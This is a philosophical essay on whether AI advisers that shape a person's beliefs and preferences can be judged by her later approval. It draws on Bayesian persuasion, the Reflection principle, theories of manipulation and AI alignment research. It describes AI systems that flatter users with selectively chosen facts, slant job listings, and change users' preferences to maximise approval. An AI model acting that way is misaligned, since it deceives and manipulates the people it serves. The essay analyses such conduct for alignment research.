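Briggs invented the case closest to the cook's. An agnostic is thinking of taking a doctorate at William James University, where all the professors believe that people may choose what to believe. She expects that studying there would change her standards and make her a theist. Reflection requires her to be 90 per cent confident now that God exists, on the supposition that she will become 90 per cent confident of it. But neither enrolling there nor the prospect of being persuaded there is evidence that God exists.

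According to Briggs, the problem with the betting argument is that some Dutch books reveal inconsistent beliefs, while others reveal only self-doubt. The one against a person who violates Reflection is of the second kind, because the bookmaker profits from a mistake she already expects to make. Her doubt may be reasonable, as it is for someone about to take LSQ. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) goes further and argues that the guaranteed loss depends on dubious assumptions of infallibility. Without them, a person can violate Reflection and avoid a sure loss, provided that her credences obey the laws of probability and she updates them correctly.

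Briggs keeps a qualified version of the principle. A person should defer to her later credences if she is certain that she will receive only true evidence and will update on it correctly, by adopting the credences she now assigns given that evidence. Few people can be certain of this, but someone who is nearly certain should come close to obeying Reflection. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, similarly says that van Fraassen's principle is about learning, or favourable changes in belief more generally. The cook therefore has to decide whether the change she foresees would be favourable before she can use the principle.

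The cook may still be able to defer even if she makes ordinary mistakes. Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock describe a character, Rational Joe, who sometimes misjudges his evidence. He can still obey Reflection because he expects his overestimates and underestimates to cancel out on average. The cook can't expect that if the governor would push most of her errors towards approval.

The cook could still defer to her later self to some extent. *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) treats a person's future self as an adviser somewhere between the gurus she should always believe and the fools she should ignore. If the cook thinks she is as likely as not to be shaped towards approval, and uses the rates in the table, her later approval supports a probability of 0.63 that the guidance serves her. If she would feel 90 per cent sure by then, she should discount that feeling, since she can foresee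 having it even if the guidance fails her.

She would have better grounds for deferring if she could say what would make her disapprove. If she expects to read the monitor herself and approve only if her blood pressure comes down, she will learn something from her later approval that she wouldn't learn if she expected to approve whatever the monitor showed. She may also want different things by then, and whether her present or later wishes should count is a separate question.

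### The prosecutor and the judge

The cook's difficulty came from expecting to reason badly later. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed that one person can steer another who reasons perfectly, just by choosing what evidence to gather. In their example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge wants only to reach the right verdict, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but he must by law report the full results, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation.

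If the prosecutor gathered no evidence, the judge would acquit everyone. If he ran tests that always revealed the truth, she would convict 30 per cent. He does better with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. When the judge sees such a result, the defendant is as likely to be guilty as not, so she convicts. She convicts 60 per cent of defendants even though she knows that only 30 per cent are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

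The method works because the judge would acquit without further evidence, so the prosecutor loses nothing when the evidence favours the defendant. He lets the tests clear 40 innocent people completely and leaves the other 30 indistinguishable from the guilty. The judge's beliefs still obey Reflection, because she has a 40 per cent chance of ending with a credence of 0 in the defendant's guilt and a 60 per cent chance of ending with 0.5, which averages to the 0.3 she started with.

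She is right about 70 defendants in 100, the 30 guilty people she convicts and the 40 innocent people she acquits. She would also have been right about 70 if she had seen no evidence and acquitted everyone. The prosecutor has gained 60 convictions without changing her accuracy. More generally, if a person understands where her evidence comes from and reasons correctly, the evidence can't make her worse off on average, by her own standards, because she could always ignore it.

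A governor could use the same method on the resident. Suppose that 30 of every 100 jobs it might recommend would suit her, and that she would refuse them all if she knew nothing more about them. By choosing which facts to find out about each job, it could get her to accept 60, only half of which would suit her. If accepting an unsuitable job were as bad for her as refusing a suitable one, she would do no worse than if she had refused them all, but the operator would fill twice as many vacancies as it would if she were fully informed.

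The judge's protection depends on assumptions that a governor may be able to break. One is that she knows the prosecutor's rule for gathering and disclosing evidence. The operator's governor never told the resident how it picked its job listings. If the judge wrongly believed the tests were perfect, the prosecutor could run a test that pointed to guilt for everyone. The judge would then convict all 100 defendants, though only 30 were guilty.

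In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the judge's preferences are also fixed, and the prosecutor cannot pay her or change what she gains from a verdict. In a survey, Kamenica (2019) distinguishes three ways to influence what people do: changing their incentives, making an action easier, and giving them information. Bayesian persuasion covers only the last. A governor could use all three by offering the resident cheap rent, arranging the move for her and choosing the facts she saw. Unlike the prosecutor, it could also change what the resident wants from a job, so that she no longer considered an unsuitable one a mistake.

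Finally, the judge updates her beliefs correctly. The resident may be less able to do so if the governor has taught her to put health risks first or let her forget how to read a contract.

Lying would not help the prosecutor against this judge. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that he gains at least as much in their model as he would under any other rules of communication, including rules that let him say anything. A judge who knew the prosecutor could lie would discount what he said. The operator's governor is more dangerous than the prosecutor mainly because the resident doesn't know what to discount.

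Repeated conversations can mislead a careful reasoner even when nobody is trying to persuade her of any particular claim. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a user who updates by Bayes' rule as she talks to a chatbot about whether a claim is true. She starts out 50 per cent confident that it is. In each of 100 rounds she voices an opinion, and the chatbot sees two facts that bear weakly on the question. It either reports one at random or tells her whatever best supports her opinion. The researchers varied how often it flattered her this way, ran 10,000 conversations at each setting, and counted how often she became at least 99 per cent confident of the falsehood.

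When the chatbot never flattered her, this hardly ever happened. When it always did, and could make facts up, it happened in half of the conversations. If the chatbot could report only true facts, the risk was lower but still rose with flattery, because the chatbot could choose which facts to mention. Warning her that the chatbot might be flattering her also lowered the risk without removing it. Once warned, she was most at risk when the flattery was occasional, because she soon noticed a chatbot that flattered her most of the time. Even when she was warned and the chatbot could report only true facts, flattery still raised the risk. A chatbot that selected true facts misled warned users more than one that made facts up, and Chandra and colleagues suggest this is because selection is harder to detect.

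The simulated user is at a disadvantage because she gets all her information from the chatbot, whereas the resident can phone a friend. But the simulated user also reasons better than any real person. The simulation suggests that confirming every job listing was accurate, or knowing that the governor might be slanting its selection, would not be enough for the resident to rule out being misled.

### Beliefs with suspect causes

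Suppose the resident learns that she lost faith in restaurants because of the listings the governor chose to show her. Should she now be less confident that cooks fare badly? Philosophers call this the problem of irrelevant influences on belief. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) begins with the familiar accusation that someone believes a thing only because she is a liberal, a Christian or an American. Such influences are so common that some philosophers worry many of our beliefs may be unjustified, while others wonder whether there is anything to worry about.

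Every belief has a cause, so having one doesn't make a belief suspect. *You just believe that because* (White, 2010) gives the example of someone who believes a friend's baby is a boy because they remember that the baby's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. The resident's belief that she sleeps better than she used to is similar if she holds it because she wakes up rested. Her belief that cooks fare badly is different, because the governor could have produced it by showing her selected listings, whether or not it is true.

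But a suspect cause may matter less when the evidence allows more than one reasonable conclusion. In *Permission to Believe*, Schoenfield (2014) defends this possibility, known as permissivism, and argues that it removes some of the worry about beliefs we owe to our schools or communities. Two careful people could read the same restaurant accounts and reach different conclusions, one hopeful and the other cautious. If both responses are reasonable, the cautious one need not change her mind just because she learns her caution came from her parents. She would have reason to change it if she learned that she had failed to meet her own standards of reasoning.

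This is only partly reassuring for the resident, because the governor may have changed her standards as well. After three years of recommendations that begin with health risks, she may fully meet her present standards when she dismisses the restaurant. Permissivism doesn't imply that every set of standards is reasonable, so she would still need a way to tell whether her new standards are better than her old ones. The agnostic at William James University would have the same problem after graduating.

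In the odds calculation, if she approves of the guidance and then learns for certain that the governor has shaped her towards approval, the probability that the guidance serves her drops from 0.63 to 0.51. The discovery removes nearly all the support her approval gave, but it doesn't count against the guidance. She would need a further reason to go below one half, such as evidence that bad governors shape people in this way more often than good ones do. If three quarters of governors that fail their residents shape them towards approval, and only a quarter of those that serve their residents do, the same discovery would lower the probability to about 0.26.

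The discovery will often be less clear than this. Yarandi's *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* describes "gray cases", in which learning where a belief came from gives a person reason to worry but not enough reason to give the belief up. He argues that the worry can still give her a practical reason to do something about it. If the resident knows that the governor chose the listings but not how, she may go on believing that cooks fare badly, but she also has a good reason to ring some of the cooks she used to work with.

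## Which preferences decide what serves a person

Even if the resident learned everything about the restaurant she never opened, she would judge it as a technician who no longer wants a restaurant, and might conclude that she is better off in the laboratory. Three years ago, when she was a cook, she might have learned the same facts and signed a lease the next day. Her past and present selves would agree on every fact and still disagree about which life is better, because they want different things.

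If guidance serves her by giving her what she wants, she has to know whether the cook's wants count, or the technician's, or both.

### A model in which preferences change

Computer scientists face this question when they build AI systems to satisfy people. Their usual model is the Markov decision process. It consists of the situations a system might be in, the actions it can take, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and a reward function that scores every step. The system looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total reward. The reward function represents what the user wants and stays the same throughout.

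Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that last assumption. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process adds a set of the person's possible cognitive states. A cognitive state, written θ, includes anything that affects how she scores the system's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each state has its own reward function, R_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′), which scores the step from situation *s* to situation *s*′ through action *a*. The rule for what happens next now covers the person's cognitive state as well as the world, so one action can both find the resident a flat and change how she feels about flats.

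The model also makes it possible to score a step by preferences that the person doesn't have at the time. The cook can have a view about the technician's life, and the technician about the cook's. For each θ there is a best policy, the one that maximises the expected value of

Σ R_θ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁)

over all the steps *t*. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best for every θ that the person could come to have.

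The main example is a man named Bob. At each step, an AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and if it does nothing, he returns to his natural state. Each step of being shown the theories scores −100 under his natural preferences and 100 under his influenced ones, while each step of being left alone scores 10 and −100 respectively. With his natural preferences, Bob wants the system never to show him the theories, even if he comes to believe them, but with his influenced preferences he wants it always to show them, even if he stops believing. No policy is best under both sets of preferences, so the case is ambiguous.

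Now suppose the system tries to maximise Bob's approval, scoring each step by the preferences he has at that moment. He starts in his natural state, so the first act of influence loses 100 points, and each later one gains 100.

| Number of steps | Total if it never influences him | Total if it always influences him |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

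If the system plans more than two steps ahead, it will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Judged by his natural preferences, ten steps of influence would score −1,000.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person can have two sets of preferences and can't change back. If her long-run average score would be higher after the change than the best she could have without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. This is because her objection counts only while she holds her old preferences, but the extra approval continues as long as the system runs. If contented technicians are easier to please than ambitious cooks, a governor that pursued approval would have a reason to turn cooks into technicians, even if its operator owned no flats.

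Even if the scores are right, concluding that Bob gains requires assuming that scores at different times can be added up, and that 100 points from influenced Bob are worth as much as 100 from natural Bob. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. Natural Bob might also try to protect himself by giving influence a much lower score, say −10,000. Influenced Bob could respond by raising his own score, and the model has no rule for where this contest should stop.

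### Eight objectives

To make a recommendation in an ambiguous case, a designer has to decide which preferences to use when scoring each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to do this. The *real-time* objective, used in the table, scores each step by the preferences the person has at that moment. They think recommender systems trained to collect clicks over a long period come close to using this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants when they click.

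The *final* objective scores the whole history by the preferences the person ends up with. This has some appeal, since people often understand their choices better in hindsight, but it ignores the preferences they held earlier. Even if there were only one step, it would have the system influence Bob, because he would approve of the influence afterwards. The operator's governor would also score well, since the technician looks back on its guidance with approval.

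Under the *initial* objective, the preferences a person starts with decide what serves her. A system with this objective leaves natural Bob alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when it starts, it keeps him one, and would pull him back if he changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also show that the objective can lead a system to change someone's preferences, using a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. If his AI assistant pushes him into poetry, he will come to hate it. Under the initial objective, the assistant should still push him into poetry and keep him writing, although he would by then score every step at −10.

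The *natural-shift* objective uses the preferences the person would probably have had at each moment without the system. It lets her grow up or change her mind as she would have anyway. It protects Bob but not Derek, who would have kept his ambition if left alone, so his assistant still pushes him into poetry. It also doesn't reward a system for improving someone's preferences beyond what would have happened without it, though people often want this from a therapist or a teacher.

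A stricter version, the *constrained* objective, scores each step by the person's preferences at that moment but doesn't allow the system to change how those preferences develop. This protects both Bob and Derek. But in most of the examples Carroll and colleagues studied, it left the system doing nothing.

The *myopic* objective counts only the next step, so it gives the system no incentive to change someone for later gain. Some influence increases reward immediately, though. Readers may enjoy clickbait the first time and then lose trust in everything the system recommends, but a system that looks only one step ahead will still show it to them. Looking further ahead solves this problem, but it also gives the system time to influence people more slowly and be rewarded for it.

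With the *privileged* objective, the designer chooses one set of preferences as correct and uses it throughout. This works if the designer chooses well, but the model includes no method for choosing. Even a good choice may not preserve those preferences. Derek's assistant, for example, could use his ambition as the standard and destroy that ambition in the process of satisfying it.

The last objective, which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD, allows only *unambiguous improvement*. A policy must be at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the system chooses one that can't be improved according to some of those preferences without becoming worse according to others. Medication for the resident's blood pressure might qualify, if both the cook and the technician would want it, but the move to the laboratory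 would not.

But the test covers all preferences she *could* come to have, so it becomes harder to pass as the governor gains power over her. If the governor could turn her into someone who resented all medicine, even the medication would fail. The test also requires some idea of what would happen if the governor did nothing, which is hard to work out in a town where it has assigned the jobs and flats for thirty years.

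### Bob and Diana

Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone on the sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she doesn't want to be nudged. If it nudges her, she becomes energetic and then wants it to nudge her in future, even when she is tired and would object. The scores are the same as Bob's, with nudges in place of conspiracy theories.

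Many people would leave Bob alone but might nudge Diana, because they think her energetic self is the better judge. Others would say she is entitled to her evening on the sofa. A general rule based only on the model's structure and scores can't treat the two differently, because the structure and scores are the same for both. The table shows what each objective recommends when Bob starts in his natural state and Diana starts out tired.

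| Objective | Bob | Derek | Reader of news | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Influence | Leave alone | News until the last step | Nudge |
| Final | Influence | Push until the last step | News | Nudge |
| Initial | Leave alone | Push | Clickbait | Leave alone |
| Natural-shift | Leave alone | Push | Clickbait | Leave alone |
| Constrained | Leave alone | Leave alone | News | Leave alone |
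| Myopic | Leave alone | Push | Clickbait | Leave alone |
| Privileged | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Unambiguous improvement | Leave alone | Leave alone | News | Leave alone |

Only the privileged objective can make the AI leave Bob and Derek alone, show the news and nudge Diana, and only if the designer picks the right preferences by hand in each case. The resident can't tell from her own change in preferences whether she resembles Bob or Diana, because both approve of what happened to them.

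### Limits on changing people

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) accept that AI systems will change what people want, and propose limits on how they do it. They criticise the unambiguous-improvement test as too conservative, because doing nothing always passes it and may often be the only option that does. In their model, a system tries to improve a person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, within five limits.

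The system must not create too much conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals, sense of who she is and deeper values. She must not look back at the end with too much regret about what happened. Her preferences must not move too far or too fast from the path they would have followed under some baseline, which could be no intervention or, for a pupil, lessons from a human tutor. The system must not make her factual beliefs less accurate where her preferences depend on them. The less certain its estimate of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

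The operator's governor would probably break the rule about factual beliefs, because the listings it selected misled the resident about how cooks fare. That governor would easily pass the test of regret, which has the same weakness as the final objective. The limit on how far her preferences may move might also rule out the serving governor, which left her without her old ambition too. Kanwal and Tran leave open how much change to allow and which baseline to use. They say these are partly moral choices, and that no intervention is a poor baseline for someone whose existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

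In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) distinguish legitimate changes in people's moral preferences, which an AI system should follow, from changes caused by inattention, bias or other arbitrary factors, which it should ignore. They argue that telling these apart requires knowing how the change came about. Knowing this would help the resident more than asking herself again whether she is content. If she lost interest in restaurants after helping a friend run one for a summer, she has a reason to trust the change that she wouldn't have if the governor had just stopped mentioning them. But the governor may have the best record of how it happened.

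Holding on to old preferences may also do harm. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) reports simulations in which the population was worse off the more firmly AI systems stuck to people's past preferences. Quickly updating the systems' picture of their users could offset some of the harm. Quick updating would stop a governor from pressing restaurant leases on a woman who genuinely no longer wanted them, but the governor would adopt her new preferences just as quickly if it had produced them itself.

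### Preferences that adapt to what is left

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive when a person forms it by adjusting, without noticing, to the options she has left. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics recommended, and from learning through experience what one likes. Someone who has tried both the country and the city and learned that she prefers the country should still prefer it when the city becomes available again, whereas someone who only adjusted to being stuck in the country may prefer the city once she can leave.

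The resident could try something similar by looking at premises and pricing ovens as if she meant to go ahead. If her old ambition came back within a week, that would suggest she had only been making the best of what the governor offered. If it didn't, she would have learned less, because a person can lose an ambition for either good or bad reasons.

The philosopher Donald Bruckner has defended adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to what they can have. Such adjustment is often sensible, and he thinks the resulting preference can be worth pursuing if the person endorses it on reflection. A man who loses a leg and comes to prefer chess to football has no reason to undo the change. But the governor may also have shaped the standards the resident uses when she reflects.

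Christoph Fehige argues that creating a new want and satisfying it does a person no good, and that what matters is avoiding frustrated wants. On this view, the operator's governor would get no credit for making the resident want laboratory work and then supplying it. But it seems the governor would get full credit for getting rid of her wish to open a restaurant, since a wish she no longer has can't be frustrated.

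Martha Nussbaum used adaptive preferences to argue that governments should not rely on what people say satisfies them. In *Women and Human Development* (2000) she describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in southern India for less than the men earned and didn't protest, because she took this to be how things were. Nussbaum instead listed things that every person should be able to do and be, whether or not she has learned to want them. Serene Khader worried that outsiders would use the idea of adaptive preferences to dismiss the judgement of poor women, many of whom know exactly what is wrong with their lives and are getting the best bargain they can. Khader proposed treating a preference as suspect only if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, it formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and she would probably give it up in better ones.

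The resident's preference for the laboratory is probably not suspect under Khader's test. She has a decent wage, a home and good medical care, so her preference doesn't conflict with her basic flourishing. The test is meant for serious deprivation, and it could identify a governor that taught people to accept hunger or violence. But the operator can get its technicians if residents simply prefer one decent life to another, and the test can't decide between those.

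### Choices that change the chooser

A governor's guidance sometimes changes people through an experience they chose. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020) defines transformative experiences as ones that radically alter a person, for instance by changing what she can know or her core values, and gives the Apostle Paul's conversion on the road to Damascus as a plausible example. L. A. Paul, the philosopher who did most to develop the idea, argues that the usual method of weighing up outcomes fails for such choices. Someone deciding whether to have a child can't know beforehand what being a parent will be like for her, and having the child may change what she cares about.

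Asking people who have already made the choice doesn't show whether it is good from the standpoint of someone who hasn't, a point made in the introduction to the podcast Mindscape's interview with Paul. The cook would have had this problem even if the governor had introduced her to a hundred honest, contented technicians. Paul suggests that a person can rationally choose a transformative experience to discover what it is like and who she will become. That might have given the cook a good reason to try the laboratory, but she couldn't use it to tell, three years later, whether the guidance had served her.

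Richard Pettigrew deliberated at length about whether to adopt a child, and concluded that in such cases he should treat himself as a group of past, present and future selves with different values. Each option gets a weighted average of the scores these selves would give it. Suppose the cook scores the restaurant at 70 and the laboratory at 50. If she opens the restaurant, her later self will still score it at 70. If she goes to the laboratory, the technician she becomes will score the laboratory at 80. With equal weights for the present and later selves, the restaurant wins by 70 to 65. If the later self has three quarters of the weight, because she will live with the result for longer, the laboratory wins by 72.5 to 70.

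So the result depends heavily on the weights, and reasonable people could choose different ones. A governor could also change the result without changing the weights. If it made the technician content enough to give the laboratory 95, the laboratory would win by 72.5 to 70 even with equal weights. To prevent this, Pettigrew's method would need a reason to give less weight to selves that the governor had created for its own purposes. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021), he observes that some changes in our values are caused by outside forces while others come from within, and that philosophers have hardly considered what changing values mean for autonomy.

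### "As judged by themselves"

A nudge is a small change in how someone presents a choice, such as making one option the default. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein say that its main aim should be to make people "better off, as judged by themselves", which seems to respect people's own values. The resident judges herself better off, so the governor appears to pass this test.

However, people's judgements may depend on the nudge. Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes Sunstein's example of Mary, who is in a cheap and basic health plan by default and prefers it. If the default were instead an expensive and generous plan, she would prefer that one. She is better off, as judged by herself, whichever plan she gets.

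Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'*, accepts that such cases are hard. He suggests either looking directly at people's welfare or finding out what informed people usually pick when they have to make an active choice. The first method requires some account of welfare other than Mary's judgement. The second could work well for health plans in a country where most people still choose their own, but it would be less useful to the resident if nearly everyone she could ask had followed the same governor.

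Robert Sugden (2017) replies that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two meanings of their test. If it means helping people to do what they already want but lack the self-control to do, he thinks it applies to relatively few cases. If it means something broader, it lets the nudge's designer substitute his own idea of welfare for that of the people being nudged. He argues that a preference that depends on context can't be used to judge which context someone should be in. That argument applies directly to the governor, because it supplies much of the context for the resident's preferences.

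Sugden would rather judge economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people than by how well they satisfy preferences. Christian Schubert objected that people sometimes want fewer opportunities, because limits help them become who they want to be. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example, in which Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order a burger. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Sugden replies that such wishes are less common than Schubert thinks and that his own approach leaves room for self-development. The resident could check her opportunities more easily than her preferences, for example by asking a bank whether it would lend her the money for a restaurant. But the operator could safely let the bank offer the loan, because she no longer wants it.

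### What she would want if she knew everything

Peter Railton proposed that what is good for a person is what she would want her actual self to want if she had full and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances and made no errors of reasoning. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids instead, so those are good for him.

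This deals well with the operator's slanted job listings, because a fully informed resident would know how cooks really fare, but less well with her changed ambition. Even with full information, the cook and the technician might reach different verdicts, and someone would then have to decide whose to use.

Other objections apply even to people no governor has influenced. David Sobel doubts that one person could know what all her possible lives would be like. The experience of living in a small religious community may depend partly on not knowing the alternatives, and someone who vividly remembered fifty other lives could not have that experience. She might live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all her memories at the end, but Sobel sees no reason to trust the verdict of someone who had just been through that. Connie Rosati adds that a person who could take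 in so much information would have changed a great deal. The resident might reasonably wonder why the wishes of someone so different from her should settle what is good for her.

Carroll and colleagues raise a more practical problem, which is how to find out a person's ideal preferences. A system could correct for bias in the answers she gives, but nobody has a reliable model of human bias. It could instead put her in an ideal state and ask her, but no such state is within reach. Roderick Firth, who judged moral questions by the reactions of an ideal observer, thought that the observer would have to be omniscient. The governor might be the only adviser with enough data to estimate what a fully informed resident would want. If she accepted its estimate, she would again be using the governor's word to support its own guidance.

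### Well-being that does not depend on wishes

All these proposals start from what someone wants and then try to correct it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects the assumption that preferences are the basic measure of what AI systems should serve. The alternatives are old. One is that well-being is simply contentment. On that view, the operator's governor serves the resident as long as she is at least as content as she would have been running a restaurant, no matter how it made her content. People who find this hard to accept often turn to an objective account, on which some things, commonly health, friendship, knowledge and achievement, make a life better whether or not the person wants them. Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities, which includes bodily health, ties to other people and planning one's own life, is a political version of the same idea.

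An objective account of what serves a person provides a standard that the governor doesn't create. If close friendships make a woman's life better, they do so even if the governor has taught her not to miss her friends. An objective account also explains how the operator's governor could have harmed her even if she is sincerely content, which is hard to explain with theories based on her present wishes. Railton objects that something can hardly be good for a person if it wouldn't appeal to her at all even when she was fully informed and thinking clearly. Amartya Sen, who developed the capability approach with Nussbaum, declined to draw up a fixed list of capabilities, partly because a fulfilling life differs from one person to another.

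Some objective standards cover both how well a person lives and how she came to live that way. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that when AI systems shape the preferences they observe, it matters whether people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, can still revise their aims, and take part in governing those systems. The resident has a job and a home, but she had no part in deciding how the governor selects its listings, and she may be too out of practice at reading leases to leave easily. By these standards, she has reason to complain about the serving governor too, even if it chose the better job for her.

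She still has to apply whichever standard she adopts. A monitor and a diary can show that her blood pressure is lower and that she sees her old friends less often. To decide whether the guidance served her, she has to weigh these changes and her lost ambition against each other. She also has to decide whether the standard is right, and three years of advice that put health first may have influenced that decision.

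## Manipulation and acceptable influence

Both the governor and people in the resident's life have shaped her standards. Her mother taught her what a decent job looks like, and her first head chef taught her to taste a sauce for salt, so she judges her mother and the chef partly by standards they gave her. She can still tell that the chef taught her well. This is the strongest objection to relying on premise 2, the claim that the governor shapes her judgement. If people couldn't assess a source that had shaped their judgement, they couldn't recognise good teaching, but they often do.

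### How people recognise good teaching

The resident knows that the chef taught her well because customers who had never met him came back for her sauces. She also later worked for a chef who disagreed with him about salt, and she could taste the difference herself. Neither fact makes her certain, since the customers might have had poor taste, but together they are good evidence, and little of it came from him. Premise 2 isn't a problem for her if she has enough such evidence. So a governor is a special case only if it leaves her with less of it than the chef did.

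One obvious difference is that an AI governor can guide a whole population. This doesn't deepen its effect on any one person, but it leaves fewer people who can give an outside opinion. If a chef had trained every cook and diner in the country, his pupils would have had trouble finding out that he used too much salt. Governments that impose a single school curriculum already limit outside opinion to some extent, so the difference is one of degree until hardly anyone is left outside the governor's influence.

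A governor may also be more skilled at influencing people than a friend is. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, point out that digital services compile detailed profiles of people and adjust what each person sees as they learn how that person responds. A good teacher also changes the lesson when she notices that a pupil is discouraged, so the difference is again one of degree. But people often catch a manipulative friend because he is clumsy, and a resident who has caught such friends might take this as a sign that she would catch the governor too.

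Parents are a more constant presence than any governor, because a small child may hardly know anyone else. But children grow up and leave home, and most parents want them to manage on their own, whereas a governor's guidance has no such natural end.

Having no rivals is the only thing that would make the governor's influence different in kind from a parent's. Teachers, friends and books contradict parents and one another, so a child can compare their views. Even a few alternatives allow some comparison, which is impossible without any. A child in a closed sect has the same problem, so it isn't specific to AI, and a resident with three competing governors and a good library would be more like an ordinary pupil. The objection therefore works against premise 2 when the governor has real rivals, and weakens as the governor replaces them.

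People also have long experience of how parents and teachers go wrong. They know that a proud father may push his son into the family firm, and they allow for it. Nobody yet has comparable experience of AI governors, though people could gain it in time.

### What counts as manipulation

The comparison with teachers leaves open which influences are acceptable. Unacceptable influence is usually called manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Three cases show where their definitions differ.

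- **A one-sided argument.** The governor tells the resident that most new restaurants in her city close within three years. This is true, but it leaves out that most of those run by experienced cooks survive.
- **A disclosed nudge.** It preselects the laboratory course on her form, and a note explains that it did so because people tend to keep a preselected option.
- **A friendly tone.** It reminds her to take her blood-pressure tablets in the manner of an old friend, and she takes them, although she ignored the clinic's letters.

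Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making, in a way she isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. They think a nutrition label is not manipulative, but putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is. By this standard, the disclosed nudge is acceptable, and the one-sided argument is manipulative if she couldn't easily discover what it left out.

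The main difficulty with requiring manipulation to be hidden is that nagging and guilt trips rarely are, yet most people would call them manipulative. Susser and colleagues suspect that such cases are usually failed attempts at concealment. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* argues that the requirement is still too strict, because clear cases of manipulation are often not hidden.

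*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user can't see. The note on the resident's form discloses the method but not the objective. If the operator preselected the course because it was short of technicians, the resident can't learn that from the note, so the nudge is only partly open.

Another approach defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) shows how hard it is to make this definition precise. Taken literally, it covers subliminal messages and hypnosis but none of the resident's three cases. If it is broadened to include any influence that works by something other than reasons, dressing smartly for an interview counts as manipulation. The broader definition also gives nearly the reverse of the right answers in the resident's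 cases, since it includes the friendly reminder but not the misleading argument, which offers her a reason.

Massimo Renzo's version avoids this. He says a manipulator intentionally interferes with a person's efforts to respond to the reasons she has, so that she does the wrong thing or does the right thing for the wrong reason. The one-sided argument is manipulation if the governor meant to mislead her. The friendly reminder is not manipulation if it gets her to think about her blood pressure, but it may be if the governor wants her to take the tablets to please it.

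On the trickery account, which Robert Noggle defended in 1996, a manipulator tries to give someone a false belief, an unsuitable emotion or a misplaced focus of attention. The one-sided argument is manipulation on this account because it leads the resident to think too much about failed restaurants. Supporters disagree about whether the belief, emotion or focus must actually be faulty, or whether the manipulator need only think it is. If only the manipulator's opinion counts, a governor that had come to rely on its own slanted figures would not be manipulating her, although she would be just as badly misled.

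Pressure works differently, by making refusal unpleasant. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who takes a drug because the doctor will be upset if he doesn't. None of the resident's cases, as described, involves pressure, but the governor could easily add it by demanding six forms from anyone who changed the preselected course, or by turning cold whenever the resident skipped a tablet.

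| Criterion | One-sided argument | Disclosed nudge | Friendly tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Yes, if the omission is hard to discover | No, unless the purpose is hidden | Probably not |
| Bypassing reason completely | No | No | No |
| Any influence other than reasons | No | Yes | Yes |
| Trickery | Yes | No | Only if the warmth misleads her |
| Pressure | No | Only if changing the option is costly | Only if refusal ends the warmth |

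Some philosophers count both trickery and pressure as manipulation, which covers more cases but doesn't explain what the two have in common. Noggle now suggests that both work by inducing a mistake, which in the case of pressure is acting against one's own better judgement. Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen think that no list of necessary and sufficient conditions can define manipulation. Cohen thinks an influence is more manipulative the more closely it resembles operating a machine.

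### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

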